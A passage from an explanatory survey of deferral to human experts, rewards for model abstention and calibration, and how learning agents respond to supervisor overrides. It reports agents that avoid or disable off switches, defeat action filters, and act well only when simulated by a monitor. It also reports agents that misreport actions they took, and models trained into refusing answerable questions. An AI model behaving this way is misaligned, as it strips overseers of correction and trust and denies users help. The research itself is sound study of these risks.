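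Verma and colleagues tested this with four simulated experts, one of whom always guessed. As they made the other three more accurate, the softmax system's calibration error for the guesser rose almost in step. The one-vs-all system still modeled the guesser well.

Better calibration did not always mean better decisions. With 4 to 20 copies of the same simulated expert in the pool, the calibration error was about 2 points for one-vs-all and 4.5 for softmax. One-vs-all was more accurate with up to 12 experts, but softmax was more accurate with 20.

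Good reliability estimates also help when the system can consult a panel and take a majority vote. In a test with ten simulated experts, only one or two of whom were perfect, a fixed panel of the five highest-ranked experts was less than 80% accurate because the weaker members could outvote the good ones. A panel whose size depended on the estimated reliabilities was about 90% accurate.

### Limited time and unequal errors

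If one expert is better than everyone else on every case, all of these systems send every case to that person. But real teams limit how many cases each person handles, and some mistakes are worse than others. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems for bank fraud, where analysts review suspicious applications for new accounts.

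The method trains a fraud classifier and a single model of the whole team. The team model takes a case and an analyst's identity and estimates the chance that the analyst will be right. It needs only one analyst's answer per training case. A solver then assigns a batch of cases to maximize the expected number of correct decisions without exceeding anyone's quota.

Assigning a batch of cases together can be much better than assigning them one at a time. Suppose Ana and Ben can each review one more case. Ana has a 95% chance of being right on the first case and 90% on the second, while Ben's chances are 90% and 50%. If Ana gets the first case because she is better at it, Ben gets the second, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.45. Swapping their cases raises it to 1.80.

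Alves and colleagues weight each training case by the cost of getting it wrong. In their main setting, a missed fraud costs about 17.5 times as much as rejecting an honest applicant. This weighting can change which analyst counts as more reliable. If ten of 100 alerts are fraudulent, an analyst who approves everyone is right on 90% of the alerts, but only 34% when each alert is weighted by its cost. An analyst who catches all ten frauds but wrongly rejects half of the honest applicants is right on only 55% of the alerts, but 83% when weighted by cost.

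The tests used synthetic applications modeled on real ones and teams of nine simulated analysts whose errors depended on the details of the case. In the main setting with the lower alert rate, the new method's errors per 100 alerts were equivalent to 3.40 missed frauds, compared with 3.63 for one-vs-all deferral, which tried the next-best analyst when the first had reached capacity, and 4.0 for random assignment. The new method was significantly better than one-vs-all in five of six settings.

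The calibration results varied more with the cost of errors. The team model was better calibrated than one-vs-all in the main setting, but one-vs-all was better calibrated when a missed fraud cost only 3.5 times as much as a false alarm. When a missed fraud cost about 88 times as much, neither method did better than random at ranking cases by how likely the analyst was to be right. A designer therefore can't assume that a method calibrated under one set of costs will stay calibrated under another.

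Alves and colleagues also object to joint training, because a classifier that specializes in the cases it keeps will do badly on the others when analysts are away and it has to decide those too. The 10% limit in Cao and colleagues' experiment shows how large that loss can be. A good router may also give the best analyst the hardest cases, which lowers that analyst's measured accuracy. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally assigning cases at random, which would give a fair measure of each person and reveal changes over time.

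### Experts whose skill changes

People get tired, lose concentration and improve with practice. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a workshop in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. In CIFAR-10H, where 2,571 crowdworkers each labeled 200 images, Mou and colleagues found only 18 workers, under 1%, whose accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second half of the session. Nine of them had passed the dataset's attention checks.

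In their model of drift, the images and the right answers stay the same and only the expert changes. The expert's reliability E becomes E(t), where t is the position of the case in the working session, and the system should defer when

E(t) ≥ P.

Drift in the expert's accuracy, E(t), matters only if it crosses the classifier's accuracy, P. Suppose the classifier is right on 84% of cases, and the expert on 95% in the morning and 75% in the afternoon. A system that uses only the expert's average of 85% always defers to the expert and is right 85% of the time. One that tracks the drift defers only in the morning and is right 89.5% of the time. If the expert's accuracy fell only from 95% to 90%, both systems would always defer.

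Mou and colleagues propose two ways to make the rejector depend on time. The simpler one gives the network a separate "defer" output for each position in the session. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one case to the next, and adds an input signal for whether the expert's last answer was right. This signal is available for every case in training but only for deferred cases in use, so between deferrals the system keeps the last known result.

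Both versions keep the softmax loss, so the implied reliability is still q/(1 − q), now computed at time t. Mou and colleagues measured accuracy and how often the systems deferred, but not calibration.

The first test used CIFAR-10 images in sequences of 50. Mou and colleagues chose three of the crowdworkers, computed how each one's accuracy changed over the session, and simulated experts whose accuracy changed in the same way. The table compares the two versions with an ordinary system that ignores time.

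| Crowdworker | Change during the session | Ordinary | Separate outputs | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | Nearly perfect, then a sharp decline | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| 1004 | A brief collapse, then recovery | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| 54 | Near-perfect for most of the session, then a partial decline | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |

They then replaced the simulated answers with the three workers' real ones. The recurrent system's gains over the ordinary one were similar to those in the simulation, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance with 200 answers. Real answers depend on how hard each image is, which the simulation ignored. But the accuracy curves used in training came from these same 200 answers, so the test doesn't show that the system could predict how a person's next session would go.

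Most of the gain came from learning the timetable, since the recurrent system lost at most 0.36 points when Mou and colleagues withheld all feedback about the expert's answers. To test a wrong timetable, they lowered the expert's accuracy by 15 points for five steps, without retraining. During the drop, the recurrent system's advantage over the ordinary one shrank from 3.3 to 2.4 points for worker 454, from 2.2 to 0.7 for worker 1004 and from 0.9 to 0.2 for worker 54. Feedback helped more in this test, by 0.2 to 0.6 points, but the version with separate outputs, which receives no feedback, did as well or better for all three workers.

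The recurrent version also had trouble with sessions longer than those in training. When the session ran ten steps longer and worker 54's simulated accuracy was ten points lower than expected, the recurrent version did 1.6 points worse than the ordinary system. The version with separate outputs reused its last output for the extra steps and outperformed the ordinary system in every such test.

The second dataset was CheXpert, the chest X-rays from the 2020 experiments, again with a simulated radiologist. The pattern of drift came from a study of 117,402 reports by radiology residents, whose drafts generally became less similar to the final reports over each day, with some recovery around midday. Mou and colleagues first scaled this pattern to the accuracy of real radiologists, between 69.5% and 88.5%, but the drift was then too small to change the decisions about deferring, so they amplified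 it until the simulated radiologist's accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. With the amplified drift, the average area under the ROC curve rose from 0.792 to 0.837 with separate outputs and 0.836 with the recurrent network. In a version based on emergency-department reports, it rose from 0.774 to about 0.807. These gains show that the method can follow strong drift, but a hospital whose radiologists drift by realistic amounts may gain little.

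The third test reused the tweets from the 2020 experiments, in sequences of ten, with three invented curves for the expert's accuracy. The recurrent version raised accuracy from 90.7% to 92.1% when the expert's own accuracy fell steadily from 100% to 55%, from 91.1% to 92.5% when the expert warmed up and then tired, and from 93.0% to 93.9% when the expert improved with practice.

A system that stops deferring to a tired expert receives no more answers from that person, so it can't detect when they have recovered. Saketos and colleagues found the same problem when a system learns from reviews while in use. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to gather feedback.

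They also warn that a system that takes over more cases as the expert tires can weaken human oversight if the system is wrong, and say that experts should remain able to override it. A file-cleaning agent that worked this way would ask a tired user less often about files that still belong to that user.

### Deferral in medical imaging

The experiments described so far used simulated radiologists. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) used the recorded decisions of real clinicians. Its system, CoDoC, works with a finished diagnostic AI that the hospital can't retrain. CoDoC uses only the AI's confidence score for an image to decide whether to accept the AI's diagnosis or send the image to clinicians.

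CoDoC learns this rule from past cases that include the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. It estimates how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score, separately for sick and healthy patients, and defers to the clinicians at scores where they do better. The designer sets how much a missed disease counts relative to a false alarm. Cancers are rare in screening, and only 243 of the 12,169 cases in the British training set were cancers, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighboring scores to avoid fitting the rule to chance patterns.

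The main test covered 25,856 women screened in England, where two people normally read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. This procedure found 67.6% of cancers and correctly cleared 96.1% of healthy women. At one setting, CoDoC deferred some cases to the same procedure, and the combination found 68.3% of cancers, correctly cleared 96.9% of healthy women, and required 1.4 fewer human readings per case.

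Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC with five commercial AI systems for tuberculosis. It reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% with three of them. They showed that no rule based on the confidence score could have significantly improved results with the other two. CoDoC also can't distinguish a fresh radiologist from a tired one, because its estimate of the clinicians' reliability depends only on the AI's score.

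The study was retrospective, so no patient's care depended on CoDoC, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical setting as hypothetical. The clinicians had read every case in the ordinary way, and they might perform differently if they saw only the cases a machine passed on to them.

Later work has found similar differences between people and AI. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system that divides liver scans between an AI and radiologists. The radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the AI at early scarring. The system reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%.

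*CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* compared an AI with one emergency physician on past chest X-rays and combined their answers instead of having one defer to the other. Flagging an image when either saw a problem caught 90% of the abnormalities but correctly cleared only 90% of normal findings, compared with 97% for the AI alone. Flagging an image only when both saw a problem raised that share to 99.5% but caught only 45% of the abnormalities. The study calls for prospective testing, because a physician who sees the AI's answer may trust it too much or be misled by its mistakes.

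## Language models rewarded for admitting they do not know

Language models often answer factual questions with no expert available. A model that doesn't know the answer can abstain, for example by replying "I don't know", but it will learn to do this only if abstaining sometimes scores better than guessing.

Most tests give a language model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so admitting that it does not know never raises its score. A guess with a chance p of being right earns p points on average, so even guessing a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance, scores better on average than saying "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this grading is one reason models keep producing hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.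 When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy is to subtract some amount k for each wrong answer, while "I don't know" still earns 0. Answering then has an expected score of

p − k(1 − p),

which is above zero when p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set k/(1 + k) equal to t and solve for k:

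k = t/(1 − t).

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 from answering, so it should answer. At 70% it expects 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. At 75% the two options are equal. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 puts the threshold at two-thirds.)

This is Chow's rule again, with c equal to 1 − t. The file-cleaning agent's penalty of 9 corresponds to t = 0.9.

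Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt such penalties and to state the threshold in the instructions. Without a stated threshold, a model has to use the same level of caution on every test, which will be too high for some and too low for others.

### Three reward levels in TruthRL

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds the penalty into the training reward. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. With a penalty of k = 1, the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

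The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer. Their rewards of 0 and −1 become 1 and −1, so training makes abstaining more likely on that question. If the group instead contains one abstention and one correct answer, the abstention gets −1 and becomes less likely. With a two-level reward, which gives −1 to both wrong answers and abstentions, the model learns nothing from the first group because the two rewards are equal.

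Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and had a larger Llama model judge the answers. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 when it could read web pages retrieved for each question. R-Tuning is an older method that trains the model to say "I don't know" on questions it got wrong in all 256 attempts.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
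|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Supervised, on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 1.4 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 15.2 |
| Two-level reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

The two-level reward produced the most right answers and almost no abstentions. TruthRL's rate of right answers was 3.7 points lower, but it halved the wrong ones. On hard questions that almost no method got right, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the two-level reward was wrong on nearly all of them.

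The habit of abstaining carried over to three other question sets. But on MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps of reasoning, TruthRL answered 15.0% correctly and 15.9% incorrectly, so a model that always abstained would have scored slightly higher.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. With a reward of a, the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds (1 + a)/2, which is 75% for a reward of 0.5 and 25% for −0.5. The model abstained on 33.7% of questions with a reward of 0.5 and 15.4% with −0.5. By the measure in the table's last column, a reward of 0 did best, with 37.2 against 34.7 for 0.5 and 30.8 for −0.5. But that measure also counts an abstention as 0, and the best reward depends on what an abstention is worth to the person who receives it. If each abstention counts as half a right answer, the model trained with 0.5 scores 51.6 and the model trained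 with 0 scores 49.2.

The choice of grader also affects how often a model abstains. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judging model with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right.

### Honest confidence in RLCR

TruthRL teaches a single threshold, which is no help to a user who needs 90% certainty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model answer every question and state its confidence, a number q between 0 and 1. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If s is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

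s − (q − s)².

The squared term is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. Its expected value, for an answer with a chance p of being right, is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The model's choice of q affects only (q − p)², which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the expected reward is highest when the model states its true confidence. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. At p = 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected reward of 0.49, while stating 1 gives 0.40 and stating 0.5 gives 0.45.

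Some penalties that look sensible are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between q and s, then at p = 0.7 a model would incur an average penalty of 0.42 for honestly reporting 0.7, but only 0.30 for falsely claiming certainty.

The reward must also encourage the model to try to answer correctly. With honest confidence, the expected reward is p², so a more accurate answer always earns more. The logarithmic score is also proper, but it can penalize a low-confidence attempt so heavily that a deliberately wrong answer earns more. At p = 0.2, an honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.30, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns exactly 0. Damani and colleagues observed this in a toy task where the model had to guess the next draw from an unknown distribution. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer with zero confidence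 nearly every time, while the one trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time. On real questions, the logarithmic version still tried to answer but was slightly less accurate. Training on the Brier score alone, with no reward for being right, reduced both accuracy and confidence to zero on real questions.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which supplies paragraphs to read with each question. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often lack the information to answer. They also tested the model on six other datasets. Calibration error is in percentage points.

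| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| The same, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

The model trained only for correctness stated a confidence above 90% on almost everything. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. With a newer model, Qwen3-8B, the error fell much less, from 36 points to 23.

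Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. When they made it answer every question and state its confidence, its calibration error was 31 points. Such a reward only teaches the model whether its chance of being right is above or below one threshold. Wei and colleagues object that a calibrated model that always answers will still give wrong answers to questions beyond its knowledge. That's true, but the developer can withhold any answer whose stated confidence is below a threshold t, and can change t without retraining.

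### When a model stops answering

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that penalizing wrong answers can teach a model to abstain on questions it could answer. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones right, with equal numbers of each, and scores 1 for a right answer, −4.5 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Answering scores 0.45 on average for an easy question and −3.4 for a hard one. The best policy is to answer only the easy ones, which averages 0.225 over all questions. But a model that starts out answering everything averages −1.475, and the quickest way for it to improve is to answer fewer questions of both kinds. An update that makes it abstain on a hard question also makes it a little more likely to abstain on an easy one.

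Once the model has almost stopped answering, it rarely tries the easy questions that would earn a reward. Che and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the pull of the reward is proportional to σ(1 − σ), where σ is the chance of answering. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. Developers often penalize the model for drifting from its original version, which should pull it back, but the same factor weakens that pull too. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −1.475 toward 0, so the model appears to be improving.

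They reproduced this with Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions. On 500 questions that the model could answer reliably, its median chance of answering fell from nearly 100% to under 1% within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the model kept answering the easy ones. In a single run with a 7B model, the chance of answering fell just as fast and recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

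GRPO can also cancel the size of the penalty for a wrong answer, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of attempts. In a group of eight with seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer gets an advantage of about −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. When answers are this rare, every penalty acts like a penalty of 1, and the confidence threshold for answering moves to 50%. A model that is 60% sure will then learn to answer, even if the designer chose a penalty of 3 to require 75%.

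TruthRL avoids this second problem because its penalty is already 1. Che and colleagues suggest that it also avoided the collapse because its training questions were easy enough that answering everything did not earn a negative reward on average. That fits the table above, where the supervised model answered everything and was right 50.7% of the time. It may also explain the failure with the rule-based checker, if the checker marked correct answers in unexpected wording as wrong. But without retrieved pages, Qwen2.5 7B started with far more wrong answers than right ones and still answered about a third of the questions after TruthRL training, so a negative average reward doesn't seem to be enough on its own to cause the collapse. In the collapse experiments, the model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first word, whereas TruthRL's models reason before they decide. Che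 and colleagues did not test refusals made after reasoning.

Their solution resembles RLCR. In training, the model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the developer applies the confidence threshold only when the model is in use. They recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score. With equal weights, the expected reward is p², where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This curve is almost flat near zero, so a model that is nearly always wrong on some kind of question gets very little extra reward for a small improvement. With double weight on correctness, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%.

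### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

A threshold is only as reliable as the model's stated confidence, and RLCR's calibration error rose from 3 points on HotpotQA to 21 on the other datasets. With an error that large, a model that states 90% confidence could easily be right only 70% of the time, which is below a 75% threshold. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead of HotpotQA, the error was 10 points on mathematics and 25 elsewhere.

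Later work has reduced this problem without solving it. *CALIBER* (2026) has the model state its confidence both before and after reasoning, which improves calibration on unfamiliar questions but leaves clear errors. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trains a separate model to estimate confidence. This outperformed methods that train the answering model itself, by a wider margin on factual questions than on mathematics. Stated confidences also tend to bunch at a few high values even after such training, though *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) spreads them out by first adding a stage of supervised training.

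Researchers disagree about how much calibration reduces performance. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that existing methods that train accuracy and confidence together can't fix overconfidence without a noticeable loss of performance. But Damani and colleagues lost less than a point of accuracy on each of their two training tasks.

### The cost of looking further

A model that doubts its answer can also look for more information, as the agents in the first section could search before asking a person. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) studies models that lose some reward each time they do this. In its question-answering task, a right answer earns 1 if the model answers directly and γ, a number below 1, if it searches first. The model should search when γ times its chance of being right after searching is at least its chance of being right now. If γ is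 0.5 and the chance after searching is 58%, searching earns 0.29 on average. A model with a 20% chance of being right without searching should therefore search, while one with a 40% chance should answer directly.

The method is to estimate these chances separately and write them into the prompt. For Qwen3-8B, Ding and colleagues started from the model's stated confidence, which was off by 62 points on average. Correcting it with a curve fitted to held-out questions cut the error to 3 points.

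The estimates made a large difference in a puzzle where one of three boxes holds a prize. The model can guess a box at once or open boxes to check, and each check shrinks the prize. Qwen3-8B followed the best strategy in 94% of games when given the probability for each box, compared with 23% when given only the amount each check shrinks the prize. Without reasoning in writing first, it managed only 20% even with the probabilities.

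The gains on realistic tasks were smaller. On 1,000 questions about obscure facts, the model earned an average of 0.213 when it always searched, 0.226 when it never searched, 0.283 when it decided for itself, and 0.293 with the estimates.

In the other task, an agent had to write code to read a data file without knowing its format. It could test its assumptions first or just run the code, and either action carried a penalty that lowered the final reward. Ding and colleagues trained one agent with this reward alone. It learned to run a test first every time, however large the penalty for testing was relative to the penalty for running the code. A second agent had the same reward but also received estimates of the likely format based on the file's name. It adjusted its behavior to the penalties and earned an average reward of 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the first agent. Including the right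 penalties in the reward was therefore not enough to teach the first agent when to test.

### From answers to actions

An agent has to decide to abstain before it does damage. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes agents asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Some canceled the flight, found no suitable seat, and only then reported the problem, leaving the user without a flight.

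Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other task differs in a single detail, such as two records that contradict each other, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts, or always refuses, gets no pair right. Across 17 models, agents correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should complete but only 59.1% of those where they should refuse or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs.

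The agents were about as careful with tasks that would change something as with tasks that only called for a report, refusing or asking in 63% and 62% of cases respectively. When the problem came to light partway through the task, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had seen the evidence. In 2.6% of the runs where it should have held back, the agent took the action and then told the user it had not.

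These were general-purpose models, so the results don't show how an agent trained with TruthRL or RLCR would behave. Neither method was designed for training agents. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that RLCR and related methods calibrate confidence in a single answer, not in the eventual success of a long task.

An agent that always abstained at the right moment would still not be seeking authorization. In TruthRL, an abstention ends the attempt and earns 0. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model stop partway through its reasoning for a fixed reward, which represents the value of whatever happens next, whether a refusal or a handover to someone else. Like Chow's c, this reward doesn't depend on who takes over or whether they would say yes or no, so training can't teach the model whom to ask or to accept being told no.

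Rewards for admitting ignorance make a model abstain when it doubts that it is right, rather than when it lacks authorization. Training it to ask for permission would also require the episode to continue after it abstains, so that a person can decide whether to grant permission and the agent's reward depends on what it does next.

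## How learning agents respond when a supervisor can override them

If a task continues after a person interrupts it, the agent can learn from the interruption and may learn to avoid the next one. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which rightly reflects that the outside boxes matter more. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for carrying boxes to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors and sort, even though the person only wanted to keep it dry.

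Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, treats interruptibility as one part of corrigibility, which means that an agent lets its creators correct the mistakes they made in building it. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, work out which learning algorithms adapt to overrides and which ignore them. For a large family of algorithms, this depends on a single term in the update rule.

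### The modified-action decision process

Researchers usually model a reinforcement-learning task as a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight. The model assumes that whatever action the agent chooses takes effect. Langlois and Everitt drop that assumption by adding a function

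P_A(a | π, s),

the probability that action a takes effect in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process, or MAMDP. If nobody intervenes, P_A is the policy itself. Suppose a file-cleaning agent chooses to delete a file with probability 0.7 and to leave it with probability 0.3, and a supervisor blocks half of the deletions. Then P_A is 0.35 for deleting and 0.65 for leaving.

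The supervisor's rule can depend on the agent's whole policy, not only on the action it has just chosen. For example, a supervisor might run the policy in a simulation or inspect the network's inner workings before letting the agent act. The function that represents this rule can also describe a faulty motor or the errors from compressing a network to fit a small device.

If overrides lower an agent's reward, it can gain by avoiding them in two ways. It can steer toward states where the supervisor interferes less, for example by hiding or disabling an off switch in advance. Langlois and Everitt call this an adversarial state incentive. It can also shape its policy so that the supervisor leaves the current action alone, which they call an adversarial policy incentive. They cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2017) in which an agent learned to defeat a trained filter on its actions.

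The second incentive, to avoid overrides, can produce behavior the user wants, even though it is called "adversarial." For example, an agent may stop proposing deletions because its user refuses them. Whether the incentive leads to compliance or deception depends on how well the supervisor's check detects harm.

Langlois and Everitt inferred these incentives from an influence diagram, a drawing of the causal links between decisions, states and rewards. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which Everitt co-wrote, redrew the diagram. The original could suggest that the agent sees the supervisor's change before it acts. In the new version, the agent sees only the state, and the supervisor's rule affects the policy through learning. Kenton and colleagues also warn that such diagrams are reliable only if nothing but the agents' decision rules adapts to the rest of the system.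 A human supervisor who tightens the rules after seeing what the agent does would break that condition. The results for particular algorithms follow from the update equations, so they don't depend on the diagram.

### Which next action the update uses

Many algorithms learn a table Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, they adjust one entry:

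Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [R + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here a is the action that took effect, R is the reward, s′ is the next state, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The term Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of what happens later, and the algorithms differ in which next action a′ they use.

| Algorithm | Next action a′ in the update |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | The action with the highest value in s′ |
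| Virtual Sarsa | An action drawn from the agent's own policy in s′ |
| Empirical Sarsa | The action that takes effect in s′, after any override |

Without a supervisor, Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa and Empirical Sarsa normally learn the same policy. Suppose the next state contains a file the agent would delete. Deleting it is worth 1 and leaving it is worth 0, but the supervisor nearly always blocks the deletion. Q-learning uses the value of the best action, which is 1. Virtual Sarsa also uses 1, except when it picks a random action to explore. Empirical Sarsa uses the value of the action that actually happens, which is usually 0. It therefore learns that this state is worth little and avoids it, while the other two learn nothing about the supervisor.

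Once in that state, however, all three choose to delete. When the supervisor replaces a deletion with "leave the file", the algorithm updates the value of leaving, the action that took effect, and the value of deleting stays at 1. Empirical Sarsa therefore accounts for later overrides but not for the one it is about to receive. This gives it the state incentive without the policy incentive, while Q-learning and virtual Sarsa have neither.

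Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if there were no overrides. The proof requires every action to take effect repeatedly in every state. If a supervisor always blocks an action, this condition fails and the agent never learns that action's value.

Empirical Sarsa may never settle on a policy. In one example with γ = 0.9, action 1 is worth 2 and action 2 is worth −2, while action 3 earns 1 and returns the agent to the same choice. The supervisor intervenes only if the agent always chooses action 3, replacing it with action 2. For an agent that always chooses action 1, choosing action 3 once is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so action 3 looks better. But for an agent that always chooses action 3, the supervisor will substitute action 2 next time, so action 3 is worth only 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 and action 1 looks better again.

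Evolution strategies, a third family of algorithms, don't use a table. They run many slightly different policies, compare their total rewards, and move toward the ones that scored best. They do not distinguish the supervisor from anything else that affects the total, so they respond to overrides in both ways. Engineers use these methods less often because ignoring the structure of the task makes learning slow.

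### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong had already found the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa for interruptions, which temporarily switch the agent to a fixed policy such as "stop moving". They treated an interruption as a change in the agent's own behavior instead of an event in the world. They call an agent safely interruptible if, however often people interrupt it while it learns, its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. In the warehouse example, such a robot would keep going outside for boxes, and a person would keep bringing it in when it rained.

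Orseau and Armstrong show that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that it still learns the policy that would be best without interruptions, but ordinary Sarsa is not. In their counterexample, the discount factor is 0.5, and the agent can stay in a state that gives a reward of 0.9 per step without interruptions or take a route that gives 1 per step but exposes it to them. Staying is worth 1.8 in total, and the other route is worth 2 if nobody interrupts. When interruptions succeed at least half the time, the second route is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay where nobody will interrupt it. Their modified version, Safe Sarsa, draws the next action in the update from the agent's own policy. Langlois and Everitt later called this version virtual Sarsa and the ordinary one empirical Sarsa.

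Constant interruptions would stop the agent from exploring, so the guarantee requires it to sometimes ignore the button while it is learning. One schedule that satisfies the proof makes the agent obey with probability 1 − c/ln(t) at step t, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, the agent would still ignore the button about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller c reduces this but slows exploration, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether a faster schedule could keep the guarantee.

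*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) proves a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealized agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. This counters the claim that a sufficiently capable reward-maximizing agent must resist being switched off, although nobody could build the idealized agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition of safe interruptibility to several agents that learn at the same time.

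An agent that ignores interruptions also fails to prepare for them. If its owner switches it off at 2 a.m. every night, it should finish or pause its work beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong say that getting an agent to do this may need a completely different solution. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes moving an interrupted agent into a simulation where it seems to go on earning reward, so that the interruption doesn't reduce its reward. Another approach, the off-switch game, keeps the agent uncertain about what its overseer wants.

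### The Simulation-Oversight experiment

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms on a small task with a flawed reward and an imperfect supervisor. The agent first chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. Completing the task properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. The agent can also abort, which ends the episode with a reward of −3.

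Whenever the agent reaches reality, the supervisor runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor replaces the agent's real action with an abort. The table shows what each algorithm learned in all 100 training runs, with the honest policy for comparison.

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
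| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

The averages follow from the rewards and the 10% chance of landing in the other place:

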